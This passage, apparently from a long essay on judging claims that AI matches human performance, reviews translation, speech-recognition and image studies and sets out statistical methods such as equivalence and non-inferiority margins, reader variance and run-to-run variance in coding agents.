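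The most telling result came from Toral and colleagues' reanalysis of Microsoft's own ratings. Microsoft's claim was about translating Chinese news, but half of the test consisted of sentences that were not first written in Chinese and were easier to translate. Crowdworkers had rated the human translation about five points higher out of 100 than the machine translation on the sentences first written in Chinese, while the gap disappeared on the rest. A model fitted only to the Chinese originals showed a significant difference. Finding it did not require new judges or whole articles.

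The two groups collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual member of the team looked for errors in machine and professional translations of 150 sentences, without knowing which was which. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 sentences, and the professional translation in 81. Word-order errors appeared in 17 of the machine's sentences and one of the professional's.

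The same paper also reports results for a second human translation, bought from another vendor, who had edited it heavily to make it read well. It had errors in 103 of the 150 sentences and often left out part of the meaning. Professional judges comparing whole articles for accuracy preferred it to the machine translation by 50% to 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hassan and colleagues would have had a better case for parity with this translation in accuracy, but not in the quality of the English, where judges preferred the vendor's translation by 61% to 18%.

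WMT soon adopted two of the paper's recommendations, using only text in its original language and letting judges see the surrounding document. In 2018 a Czech system had outscored the human translation of English news. In 2019, under the new rules, judges rated human translation significantly higher than the same system. The articles and human translations had also changed, so the rules may not account for all of the reversal.

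### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Human translations no longer always rank highest under the stricter methods. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used recent texts in their original language, kept the documents whole and employed professional annotators. For news, speech and social media, they also picked passages that a program predicted would be hard to translate. The human translation was in the top group, whose members are statistically tied, for only 6 of 15 language pairs, and at least one machine translation ranked above it in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

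This is much better evidence than the 2018 claim had, because the test corrects the faults that undid that claim. But the test still compares machines with one commissioned translation per language pair, and the choice of translation could matter a lot. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 among the 2026 entries, and machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3. The judge may favour text that stays close to the original's sentence structure, so this result needs confirmation from human judges.

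Human judges are not fully reliable either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that their agreement falls well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions, especially in languages with little training data. Collecting more ratings will average out careless ones, but it won't correct for leniency that most of the annotators share. This limit applies even to WMT's 2026 human evaluation, which contains 102,060 annotated items according to *In the Blind* (2026).

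Good results also do not extend to every language. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), human translations of medical text into Tetun, a language of East Timor, averaged 4.43 out of 5, while a language model's averaged 4.02.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects machine translation failures in any language. Contributors submitted 3,456 examples that at least eight of ten leading systems got wrong, each with rules for checking a translation. In one example, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," three leading systems used a feminine Czech word for "nurse", although the record implies that the nurses are men. The best model passed about 42% of the examples in the main evaluation set, while the contributors' own translations passed nearly all.

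These scores do not contradict WMT's. The contributors kept an example only if their own translation passed and most machines failed, which guaranteed the human lead, and Zouhar and colleagues say that the examples may not resemble typical text. When 22 other annotators rated a sample without seeing the rules, the human translations scored 81 out of 100 and the best model 77. With the rules in view, the scores were 91 and 68. The annotators had evidently overlooked or forgiven some of the mistakes until they saw the rules. The models could also avoid most of the mistakes when they received the rules before translating, which raised their average pass rate from 7% to 90%.

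A machine can match or beat a commissioned translation on average and still make mistakes that a competent bilingual would not. WMT supports a claim about average quality in the languages it covers. A hospital or court that cannot tolerate a single serious error needs evidence about rare failures, which average scores do not provide.

### Open results and private tests

Translation researchers found the faults in Microsoft's claim because Microsoft had published its translations and ratings. Few benchmarks are that easy to check. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Roughly half were meant to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half included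 reasons to think that they measured what they should. A benchmark without a stated justification may still be a good test, but readers have no way to tell. The review also found that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that researchers routinely publish each question, the test conditions, and every response with its score. Its companion archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Models produce these responses in any evaluation, so publishing them requires no new testing, though someone has to convert and check the files. The bAbI clusters came from such data. Readers could also use it to check whether a parity claim depends on a few easy items, which they cannot tell from an average.

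Publishing a test's questions and answers risks leakage, because they can enter the next model's training data and its score may then reflect memory. A private test set reduces this risk, but it also prevents outsiders from finding a faulty answer key, an unrepresentative selection of items or an unfair human comparison. The audits of physics benchmarks showed how misleading a faulty key can be. Secrecy also does not prevent gradual fitting. If developers can submit systems repeatedly and see each score, they can keep the changes that raised it, as they can with a public test.

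The case for releasing item-level results allows for compromises, such as holding some items back, giving verified researchers access, or publishing everything after a fixed delay. For parity claims, the best of these seems to be WMT's practice of collecting new texts each year, testing the systems, and then publishing the texts, translations and human ratings. The systems have had little chance to train on the material, and critics can examine it afterwards. But comparing systems across years is expensive. Zouhar and colleagues note that human ratings from different evaluations are not on the same scale, so a fair comparison with a new system means rating the older ones again.

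If the questions must stay secret, for example because they are too expensive to replace every year, independent auditors could still inspect them along with the human and machine answers. When a parity claim is based on a private test without such an audit, the public has to trust the test's owner on the same points that went wrong in 2018.

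## Whether parity survives a change of conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, such as a new accent, a worse microphone or, for a model tested on written biology questions, work in a laboratory. Most systems make more errors after such a change. People often do too, so a rise in the machine's error rate doesn't by itself count against a parity claim. What matters is how far the machine's error rises compared with people's on the same new cases. With *M* for the machine's error rate and *H* for people's, this relative degradation is

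$$R = (M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}) - (H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

If *R* is positive, the machine's performance has dropped more than people's has. A machine that exactly matched people on the old cases will trail them by *R* on the new ones.

### From Switchboard to CallHome

We can use the two halves of the NIST test to check whether parity survives a change of conditions. IBM's researchers trained their recogniser on about 1,960 hours of calls like those in the Switchboard half and only 15 hours of CallHome calls, so it had little training on conversation between relatives. Both companies scored people and a machine on both halves, so we can also compare each machine with the other company's transcribers.

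| Machine and people compared | Rise in machine's error (points) | Rise in people's error (points) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's machine, IBM's best transcriber | 4.8 (5.5 → 10.3) | 1.7 (5.1 → 6.8) | +3.1 |
| Microsoft's machine, Microsoft's transcribers | 5.2 (5.8 → 11.0) | 5.4 (5.9 → 11.3) | −0.2 |
| Microsoft's machine, IBM's best transcriber | 5.2 | 1.7 | +3.5 |
| IBM's machine, Microsoft's transcribers | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

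The two machines got worse by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the human results. Either machine looks fragile compared with IBM's transcriber, but at least as robust as a person compared with Microsoft's transcribers. Each company drew the conclusion its own figures supported. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* attributes the machine's larger loss to the mismatch with its training data, while *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* says the machine's performance "aligns almost exactly" with people's on both halves.

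IBM's choice of its best transcriber hardly affects this result, because the error rates of all three transcribers, with or without checking, rose by only 1.6 to 2.6 points. The two companies' transcribers worked under different conditions, so Microsoft's comparison suits a claim about replacing its vendor's routine service, while IBM's suits a claim about how well people can cope with a new kind of conversation.

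CallHome was probably not much of a shift for the people, because most adults have spent far more time listening to friends and relatives than to strangers discussing an assigned topic. *R* therefore reflects how much experience each side already had with the new conditions, as well as how well it adapts to unfamiliar ones.

### The same people on old and new images

The cleanest comparison of this kind comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, and claims of superhuman accuracy on it date from 2015. In 2019 researchers built a second test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues then tested both people and models on the two sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of the team spent two months learning the categories from the original collection,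 then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, shuffled together.

Each person's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between the old images and the new ones. The three models the paper compares with them in detail lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points. The best of these, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. It had outscored two of the five people on the old images but scored below all five on the new ones.

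Crowdworkers agreed somewhat less often on the labels of the new images, which suggests that these images are harder. That could explain part of the drop in the models' scores, but harder images should have lowered people's scores too.

Three of the five people had seen the test images months earlier while preparing the answer key. Memory is unlikely to explain the stable scores, since the scores of the two who had not seen the images changed by only 0.9 and 0.7 points. All five had a 400-page guide and 100 example pictures per category, so the result may not hold for casual viewers. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the study is now more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about current systems.

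### Accent and dialect

Studies of accent in speech recognition have rarely included human scores. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using clips matched by age, gender and length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, at 27% and 15%, within three years of the company's second parity announcement. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' clips were useless, against 1.6% for white speakers.

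Pronunciation seems to be the main cause of the gap in error rates, because the gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Dialect mattered more than race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

The machines' error rate was 16 points higher for one group than for the other, but Koenecke and colleagues used human transcripts only as reference answers, so we don't know how much worse people would have done with the first group. There is reason to think many would have done worse. In *Testifying while black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, whose certifying organisations require 95% or 98% accuracy. On everyday sentences in African American English, the reporters got 82.9% of the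 words and 59.5% of whole sentences right, according to the lead author's own account, Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*. Their error rate was at least 12 points above what their certificates implied. That is close to the machines' 16, though the comparison is loose because the speakers, recordings and working conditions differed.

The reporters' certificates had the same weakness as a parity claim based on Switchboard, since the test did not cover nonstandard dialects. Listeners who grew up with the dialect would presumably set a stricter standard. Recruiting them takes more than matching by race, because Black reporters did not score significantly higher than white ones.

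Newer speech recognisers have not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English, comparing a standard accent in each set with the one the systems found hardest. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. With 16 systems, however, a correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Some of the systems also had aims other than record accuracy, such as covering more languages. Even so, the results give good reason not to assume that the gap will close by itself.

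A system's average error can fall while a particular weakness remains. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two features of African American English in 10,036 utterances. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the speech recognisers made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

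Accent can also matter much less than the state of the recording. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people asking banking questions and then degraded the recordings artificially. Averaged over the models, the error rate was 6.0% on clean audio, 11.8% with added noise and 20.0% with competing voices. It reached 28.6% in the hardest condition, which combined the effects of different devices, audio compression and quieter speech. For ten of the eleven model set-ups, the error rates for the hardest and easiest accent groups differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 points.

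The exception was a model called Qwen3-ASR when it received audio in one-second pieces, as it might in a live service. Its error rate on Scottish speakers rose from 11.4% with complete recordings to 22.2% with one-second pieces. For speakers from southern England, the same change added only 1.1 percentage points. A tester who used only complete recordings for Scottish speakers, and tried one-second pieces only with southern English speakers, would have missed the problem.

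Haq and colleagues tested no human listeners either. Competing voices and a bad line would trouble a bank clerk too, so we can't tell from the 22.6-point rise between clean audio and the hardest condition whether the models are less robust than people. The rise still matters to customers, because some systems heard "60 days" as 6 or 16, and the assistant then confidently totalled spending for the wrong period.

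### Noise and noise removal

The best recent speech recognisers hold up better in noise than people do. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe clean recordings, noisy ones, and noisy ones that software had tried to clean up. They could pause and replay the recordings. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

| Word accuracy (%) | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Noisy speech after the most damaging clean-up program |
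|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 69.0 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 77.9 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

On clean speech, all four machines scored within three points of people. In noise, people lost 9.5 points, QuartzNet lost 36.4 and Parakeet lost only 2.0. No one could have predicted from the clean scores alone which machine would fall far behind and which would pull ahead.

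Parakeet and Whisper had trained on very large collections that included noisy speech, so noise was hardly new to them. Those collections probably contain much less speech that has been through a clean-up program. Every clean-up program in the experiment made transcription harder than noise alone did, both for people and for these two machines. From clean speech to the output of the most damaging program, people lost 26.1 points, Parakeet 23.6 and Whisper Turbo 20.2. Parakeet's robustness advantage over people therefore shrank from 7.5 points in noise to 2.5, while Whisper Turbo's barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.9.

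Whether Whisper Turbo was more robust to noise than people were depends on how the increase in errors is measured. Its error rate rose by 4.0 percentage points, from 1.9% to 5.9%, while people's rose by 9.5 points. But its rate grew by a factor of 3.1, slightly more than people's 2.9. The increase in points is usually more useful, because somebody has to correct the extra errors, but a report that gives all four error rates lets readers calculate either measure.

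The averages also make Whisper look more reliable than it is. The model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, and in a larger set of recordings, one of its transcripts contained more than 20 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted such transcripts as 0% accurate instead of letting them pull the average far below zero. That is a sensible way to compare typical performance, but it hides a kind of failure that a human transcriber would hardly ever produce.

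People did better than speech recognisers with a less familiar kind of audio damage. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, had 29 online workers write down licence plates that a synthetic voice spelled out over a simulated emergency radio with transmission errors. The workers heard each recording once. They were generally more accurate than Whisper and Google's recogniser, and their lead was clearest when the errors came in long bursts. Both recognisers were older systems, and newer ones may have caught up.

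*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports a much larger human lead on audio puzzles with overlapping voices, heavy noise and distorted speech. Nine volunteers averaged 52%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 9 of 131 puzzles, or 6.9%. This is weak evidence. Many of the puzzles came from, or resembled, tests that websites use to keep out machines, so the material favoured people. The volunteers seem to have attempted only 23 puzzles, their scores ranged from 30% to 83%, and several of the other models were small versions of Whisper. The paper also describes human performance as "near-perfect", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 52%.

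### A voice that few people understand

Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, built a speech recogniser for one Czech teenager with a spinal injury. The speaker breathes through an opening in the windpipe and has severe dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speech. Unmodified Whisper recognised none of the speaker's words. The researchers trained a smaller version of the model on ordinary Czech, simulated impaired speech and about 27 hours of the speaker's own recordings.

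They then compared it with people on 25 recordings of one to three words, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words. The recogniser's error rate was 56.5%, far lower than the average of 118.2% for eight strangers (extra characters can push the rate above 100%) and lower than the average of 70.8% for four of the speaker's assistants. The best assistant, at 42.3%, beat the machine by a statistically significant margin. That assistant was also one of the paper's authors, had prepared the recordings, and knew what the speaker was likely to say. The other three averaged about 80%.

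The test changed the conditions for the assistants. In ordinary life they can watch the speaker's lips, follow the conversation and check that they have understood. In the test they had only isolated sound, which was what the recogniser had trained on. It therefore did better than most of the assistants at a task they rarely do, and we can't infer that it would understand the speaker better face to face. The recogniser's error rate was 63.7% on spontaneous conversation and 43.3% on scripted dialogue. Although it has trouble with the names of rockets, the speaker still finds it useful.

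### What a certificate should test and what it should exclude

Nobody can test every possible shift, so a certificate has to name the conditions it covers and those it does not. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the error rates of the best recognisers at about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, and lists slang, emotion, noise, overlapping voices and distance from the microphone among the things that affect accuracy. Which of these to test depends on where the system will work. For a British company that wants to transcribe its customers' telephone calls, a reasonable division might look like this:

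| Change of conditions | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Callers' accents and dialects | Test, with a score for each group | The company can't choose who phones |
| Slang, anger and distress | Test | Complaints are full of them |
| Noise, bad lines and overlapping voices | Test, alone and combined with accents | Two changes together can do damage that neither does alone |
| Live transcription and noise-removal software | Test exactly as installed | Either can change the result for the same speaker |
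| Whispered speech | Exclude | Rare in such calls, and unreliable on some systems |
| Severely impaired speech | Exclude, and pass the call to a person | A general recogniser may understand nothing |
| Languages other than English | Exclude | Staff can spot these calls and send them elsewhere |

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven dictation systems, supports naming exclusions this specifically. All 17 English clips with a fan running had error rates below 30% on every system, but 13 of 16 whispered clips exceeded 30% on at least one. Error rates were below 5% on several European-language test sets and between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic, although part of the Arabic error may come from the lack of a standard spelling. A general claim about "noisy speech" or "multilingual speech" would hide these differences.

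An exclusion is useful only if someone can recognise the excluded case and handle it another way. A bank can send Arabic calls to an Arabic speaker, but it can't reasonably ask customers with Scottish accents not to phone. A certificate that excluded their accent would only move the blame for bad transcripts from the developer to the bank. If a condition is certain to arise in use, the developer should have to test the system under it before the system is certified.

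Each tested condition needs its own human baseline, because a baseline from clean recordings can't show how people cope with bad ones. Collecting one need not take much work. For *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), the researchers checked their recogniser on 600 clips and had a second person transcribe 100 of them, probably about an hour and a half of audio. The machine differed from the human transcripts on 5.14% of words, while the two people differed from each other on 2.57%. The paper calls this gap modest, but because it reports the human figure, readers can see that the machine's rate was twice as high and judge the gap for themselves.

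The certificate should also state the error rates, since a machine can match people in a condition where both do badly. Matching court reporters who get 17% of the words wrong would not make a machine fit to record testimony. The results also apply only to the version tested. Metzger and colleagues found that the error rate on a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of systems to the next, while the systems stayed reliably accurate on mainstream American English. A certificate should therefore lapse when the developer replaces the model, and be renewed only after someone repeats the tests on the accents and conditions the certificate names.

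## How much evidence a verdict of parity needs

People and machines are tested on a limited number of cases, so part of any difference between their scores is luck. Researchers often use a significance test to calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one they found if the two were equally good. If this probability, called the *p*-value, is below 5%, they call the difference statistically significant. Hassan and colleagues based their 2018 translation claim on such a test, counting no significant difference as parity.

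Under that rule, small studies are the most likely to produce a verdict of parity. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, a guide for clinical researchers, that a non-significant result can mean either that two treatments are equally good or that the study was too small to tell them apart. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

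*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) calculates the statistical power of tests like the one behind the translation claim. Hassan and colleagues had 1,629 ratings of the human translation, but these covered only 181 different sentences, 92 of them first written in Chinese. Nine ratings of one sentence make its score more reliable but give no information about other sentences. On those 92 sentences, the human translation scored higher than one of Microsoft's systems 52 times and lower 40 times. A study would need about 385 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. With 92, the chance is about one in three, so such a study would usually find "parity" even if the human translation were better. When Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger sample, the claim did not hold.

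Medical researchers have long made the same mistake of inferring equivalence from a non-significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers had made this mistake.

The mistake persists in comparisons of AI with doctors. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* pools studies that report the AUROC, which is the chance that a reader gives a random patient with the disease a higher suspicion score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AI led by 0.018 (*p* = 0.378). Leaving out some of the studies raised the lead to 0.037 and lowered the *p*-value to 0.094. The paper treats this as further support for comparable performance, but a larger gap with a smaller *p*-value is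 stronger evidence of a difference. The conclusion that AI is no worse may still be right. The main result implies that the true difference is probably between about −0.02 and +0.05, which leaves little room for AI to be much worse. The paper could have led with this range, since it is the relevant evidence.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Only an infinite sample could show exact equality, as *Through the looking glass* notes, so researchers choose an equivalence margin before they see the results. They then calculate a confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and compare it with the margin. In the table below, δ is the margin and the difference is the machine's error rate minus people's, so a positive difference means the machine is worse.

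| Test | What it can establish | When the machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The machine makes fewer errors than people | The whole interval is below 0 |
| Non-inferiority | The machine is worse by less than δ, if at all | The upper end of the interval is below δ |
| Equivalence | The two differ by less than δ in either direction | The whole interval lies between −δ and δ |

Researchers usually test equivalence with a 90% interval. As *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains, this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, uses a stricter 95% interval for non-inferiority trials of drugs.

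A difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 percentage points between the two languages. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the versions still counted as equivalent because the gaps were at most 4.8 points. A test can also have too few questions to show equivalence within its margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, used a margin of two points on a collection of 1,037 questions but ran no equivalence test on an official exam of 77 questions, where a single answer is worth 1.3 points.

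Non-inferiority is usually the right test for a parity claim, because a machine that outperforms people should also pass. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about replacing human annotators with language models. An equivalence test would reject a model that improved on the people it replaced. It suits cases where a difference in either direction would be a fault, as with two language versions of the same puzzle.

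Careless work makes both non-inferiority and equivalence easier to show. In a superiority trial, researchers have a reason to prevent badly delivered treatments, which hide the difference they hope to find. Axelsson warns that in a non-inferiority trial, the same sloppiness can produce the result they want. Similarly, a developer who hires hurried transcribers or inattentive judges can more easily show that an AI system matches humans.

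### The 2016 result with a margin

Microsoft's machine beat its transcribers on Switchboard by 0.1 percentage points, about 21 words in 21,400. Stolcke and Droppo report that three standard tests found no significant difference between the two. We need an interval estimate to find out how large a difference would still be compatible with the data.

It would be wrong to treat the 21,400 words as independent pieces of evidence. Someone who mumbles or has a bad line causes many errors at once, so a better unit is the speaker, of whom there were 40. Averaged over speakers, the machine's error rate was 6.1%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.8 points. The transcribers' was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of rates helps, because a difficult speaker raises both and partly cancels out of the difference. The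 standard deviation of the difference is

$$s_d = \sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.4^2 - 2(0.65)(2.8)(3.4)} \approx 2.65$$

Dividing by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of about 0.42 points, which is the typical distance between an average from 40 speakers and the true one. For a 90% interval with 40 speakers, we go 1.685 standard errors either side of the observed difference:

$$-0.1 \pm 1.685 \times 0.42 \approx -0.8 \text{ to } +0.6$$

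The machine could therefore be up to 0.8 points better than the transcribers or up to 0.6 points worse. With a margin of one point, it passes both the equivalence and the non-inferiority test. With a margin of half a point, it passes neither, but that result is inconclusive and does not show that the machine is worse.

The choice of unit affects the result a great deal:

| What counts as an independent piece of evidence | 90% interval (points) | Equivalent within 1 point? | Within half a point? |
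|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 21,400 words | −0.47 to +0.27 | Yes | Yes |
| Each of 40 speakers | −0.81 to +0.61 | Yes | No |
| Each of 20 calls | −1.12 to +0.92 | No | No |

The first row treats every word as either right or wrong and ignores the link between the two transcripts. The last row is a worst case, in which the two speakers in a call always have the same difference between machine and human error. Two people on one call share a topic, so the truth probably lies between the second row and the third.

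The calculation also assumes that the 40 speakers are like a random sample of the people we care about, that their average is roughly normally distributed, and that the reference transcripts are correct. It gives every speaker equal weight, however little they said. Since 36 of the speakers were in the machine's training data, the interval can't be applied to callers whose voices are new to the machine.

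Anyone who chooses a margin for the 2016 result now already knows which margins the machine would pass. A new study could set a margin of half a point in advance and then find enough speakers. If the machine and people were truly equal and speakers varied as much as these did, about 175 speakers would give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The four extra sets of calls on which IBM tested its recogniser have more than enough speakers, but no human baseline.

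### The people are a sample too

The interval accounts for chance in which speakers were in the test, but not in who transcribed them. Microsoft used one vendor's transcription process, so its data can't show how much vendors differ.

IBM's measurements in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* give a rough idea of how much individual transcribers differ. After a colleague checked their work, the three transcribers had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. Adding that much variation to the Microsoft comparison widens the interval only slightly, to between −0.9 and +0.7. But these three were hand-picked, worked for the same company and had the same checker, so transcribers from different companies probably vary more. Three people are also very few for estimating an average. The 90% interval for the average transcriber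 of this kind runs from about 4.9% to 5.7%, which includes the 5.5% error rate of IBM's own recogniser.

An interval that covers only the speakers can mislead, as the CallHome half of the test shows. Excluding the two people who shared a telephone with a more talkative speaker, Microsoft's machine had an average error rate of 11.8% and its transcribers 12.7%, with a correlation of 0.80. The same calculation gives an interval from about −2.0 to +0.2 points, so the machine would pass a non-inferiority test even with a margin of half a point. Yet on the same calls, IBM's transcribers had error rates of only 6.8% to 7.8% after checking, while Microsoft's machine had 11.0%. Some of that gap comes from working conditions rather than chance in who did the work, but sending more calls to Microsoft's vendor would not have revealed it.

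### Many readers and many cases

Medical researchers deal with this problem by having many doctors read many of the same cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes the usual analysis, which treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. In simplified form, with *R* readers and *C* cases, the uncertainty in the difference between the machine and the average doctor is

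$$\text{Variance} \approx \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{RC}$$

The first term comes from differences in skill between doctors, the second from cases that favour the machine or the doctors, and the third from particular doctors having trouble with particular cases. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. If *R* is 1, as with Microsoft's vendor, the first term stays at full size however many cases are added.

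*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports PANORAMA, a large study in which 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries, with a median of nine years' experience, read CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The reference answers came from tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up, so they did not depend on other radiologists' opinions of the scans. The researchers had registered a plan to test first for non-inferiority, with a margin of 0.05 in AUROC, and then for superiority.

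The AI system scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88, so the system passed both tests. Their 95% intervals, 0.89 to 0.94 and 0.85 to 0.91, overlap, but this does not contradict the result. Because the system and the radiologists read the same scans, the difference between their scores is more certain than either score alone, as with the Switchboard speakers.

PANORAMA supports a claim about the average radiologist reading scans in a study, which is much stronger support than most parity claims have. It doesn't show that the system beats the best radiologists or that patients would benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, found no evidence yet that such systems lead to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

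### Repeated runs and the best of many attempts

A conventional speech recogniser normally gives the same transcript each time it processes a recording, but an AI agent's results often vary from run to run, which adds a third source of chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires an agent to fix a reported fault in real software. They tested three models, each with two sets of supporting software and at two settings for randomness. For a given set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

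Turning the randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change a word. In one pair of runs, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task.

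Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs about nine runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These runs average out only the random variation in the agent's own results, because they add no new tasks or people. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each pairing of agent and model on a single task, which is a good way to measure how consistent an agent is at that task but not how good it is at others.

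Reporting only the best run biases the score upward. With the same standard deviation, the best of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the agent's true score, which is more than many of the improvements researchers report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after seeing the results. Developers can avoid this bias by deciding the number of runs in advance and reporting their average.

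Evaluators can legitimately give the agent several attempts at each task if they say so in their claim. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Whether it matched a programmer who solved 40% would depend on which of the three figures we used.

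Pass@5 is a fair measure if the user can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running reliable tests on the code. Someone who has to trust the first answer should look at the single-attempt figure, and someone who needs the same task done correctly every day should look at pass^5. If the AI system gets five attempts and a reliable way of picking the best, the human baseline should also allow five attempts, or at least time to check and revise.

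### Setting the margin from the cost of errors

The simplest way to set a margin is to calculate how many extra errors would cancel the benefit of using the machine. Suppose a firm saves 20 pence per hundred words by replacing its transcribers, and each extra error costs it an average of 40 pence in corrections and complaints. Half an extra error per hundred words would use up the saving, so the margin should be less than half a point, and the 2016 result would not be enough evidence for this firm. If each extra error cost 10 pence, the firm could accept a margin of almost two points, and the same result would be ample evidence.

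This method can also show that a test is impractical. If an error in a court transcript cost £10 on average, the margin would be 0.02 points, and a non-inferiority study would need more than 100,000 speakers if they varied as much as those on Switchboard. A court would do better to keep a person checking the transcripts. Using an average cost also assumes that the machine's errors are as serious as the transcribers'. They may not be, since the 2016 machine substituted more words than the transcribers did and omitted fewer.

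When costs are hard to estimate, medical researchers often require a new treatment to keep at least half of the established one's benefit. Axelsson gives the usual rule, that the new treatment may fall short by a margin of at most half a cautious estimate of the established treatment's advantage over a placebo. One could apply this rule to speech recognition by substituting an older recogniser for the placebo. Microsoft's human transcribers had an error rate of 5.9%, 2.1 points lower than the 8.0% of IBM's 2015 recogniser, so the margin would be at most about one point, and less after allowing for uncertainty in the 2.1.

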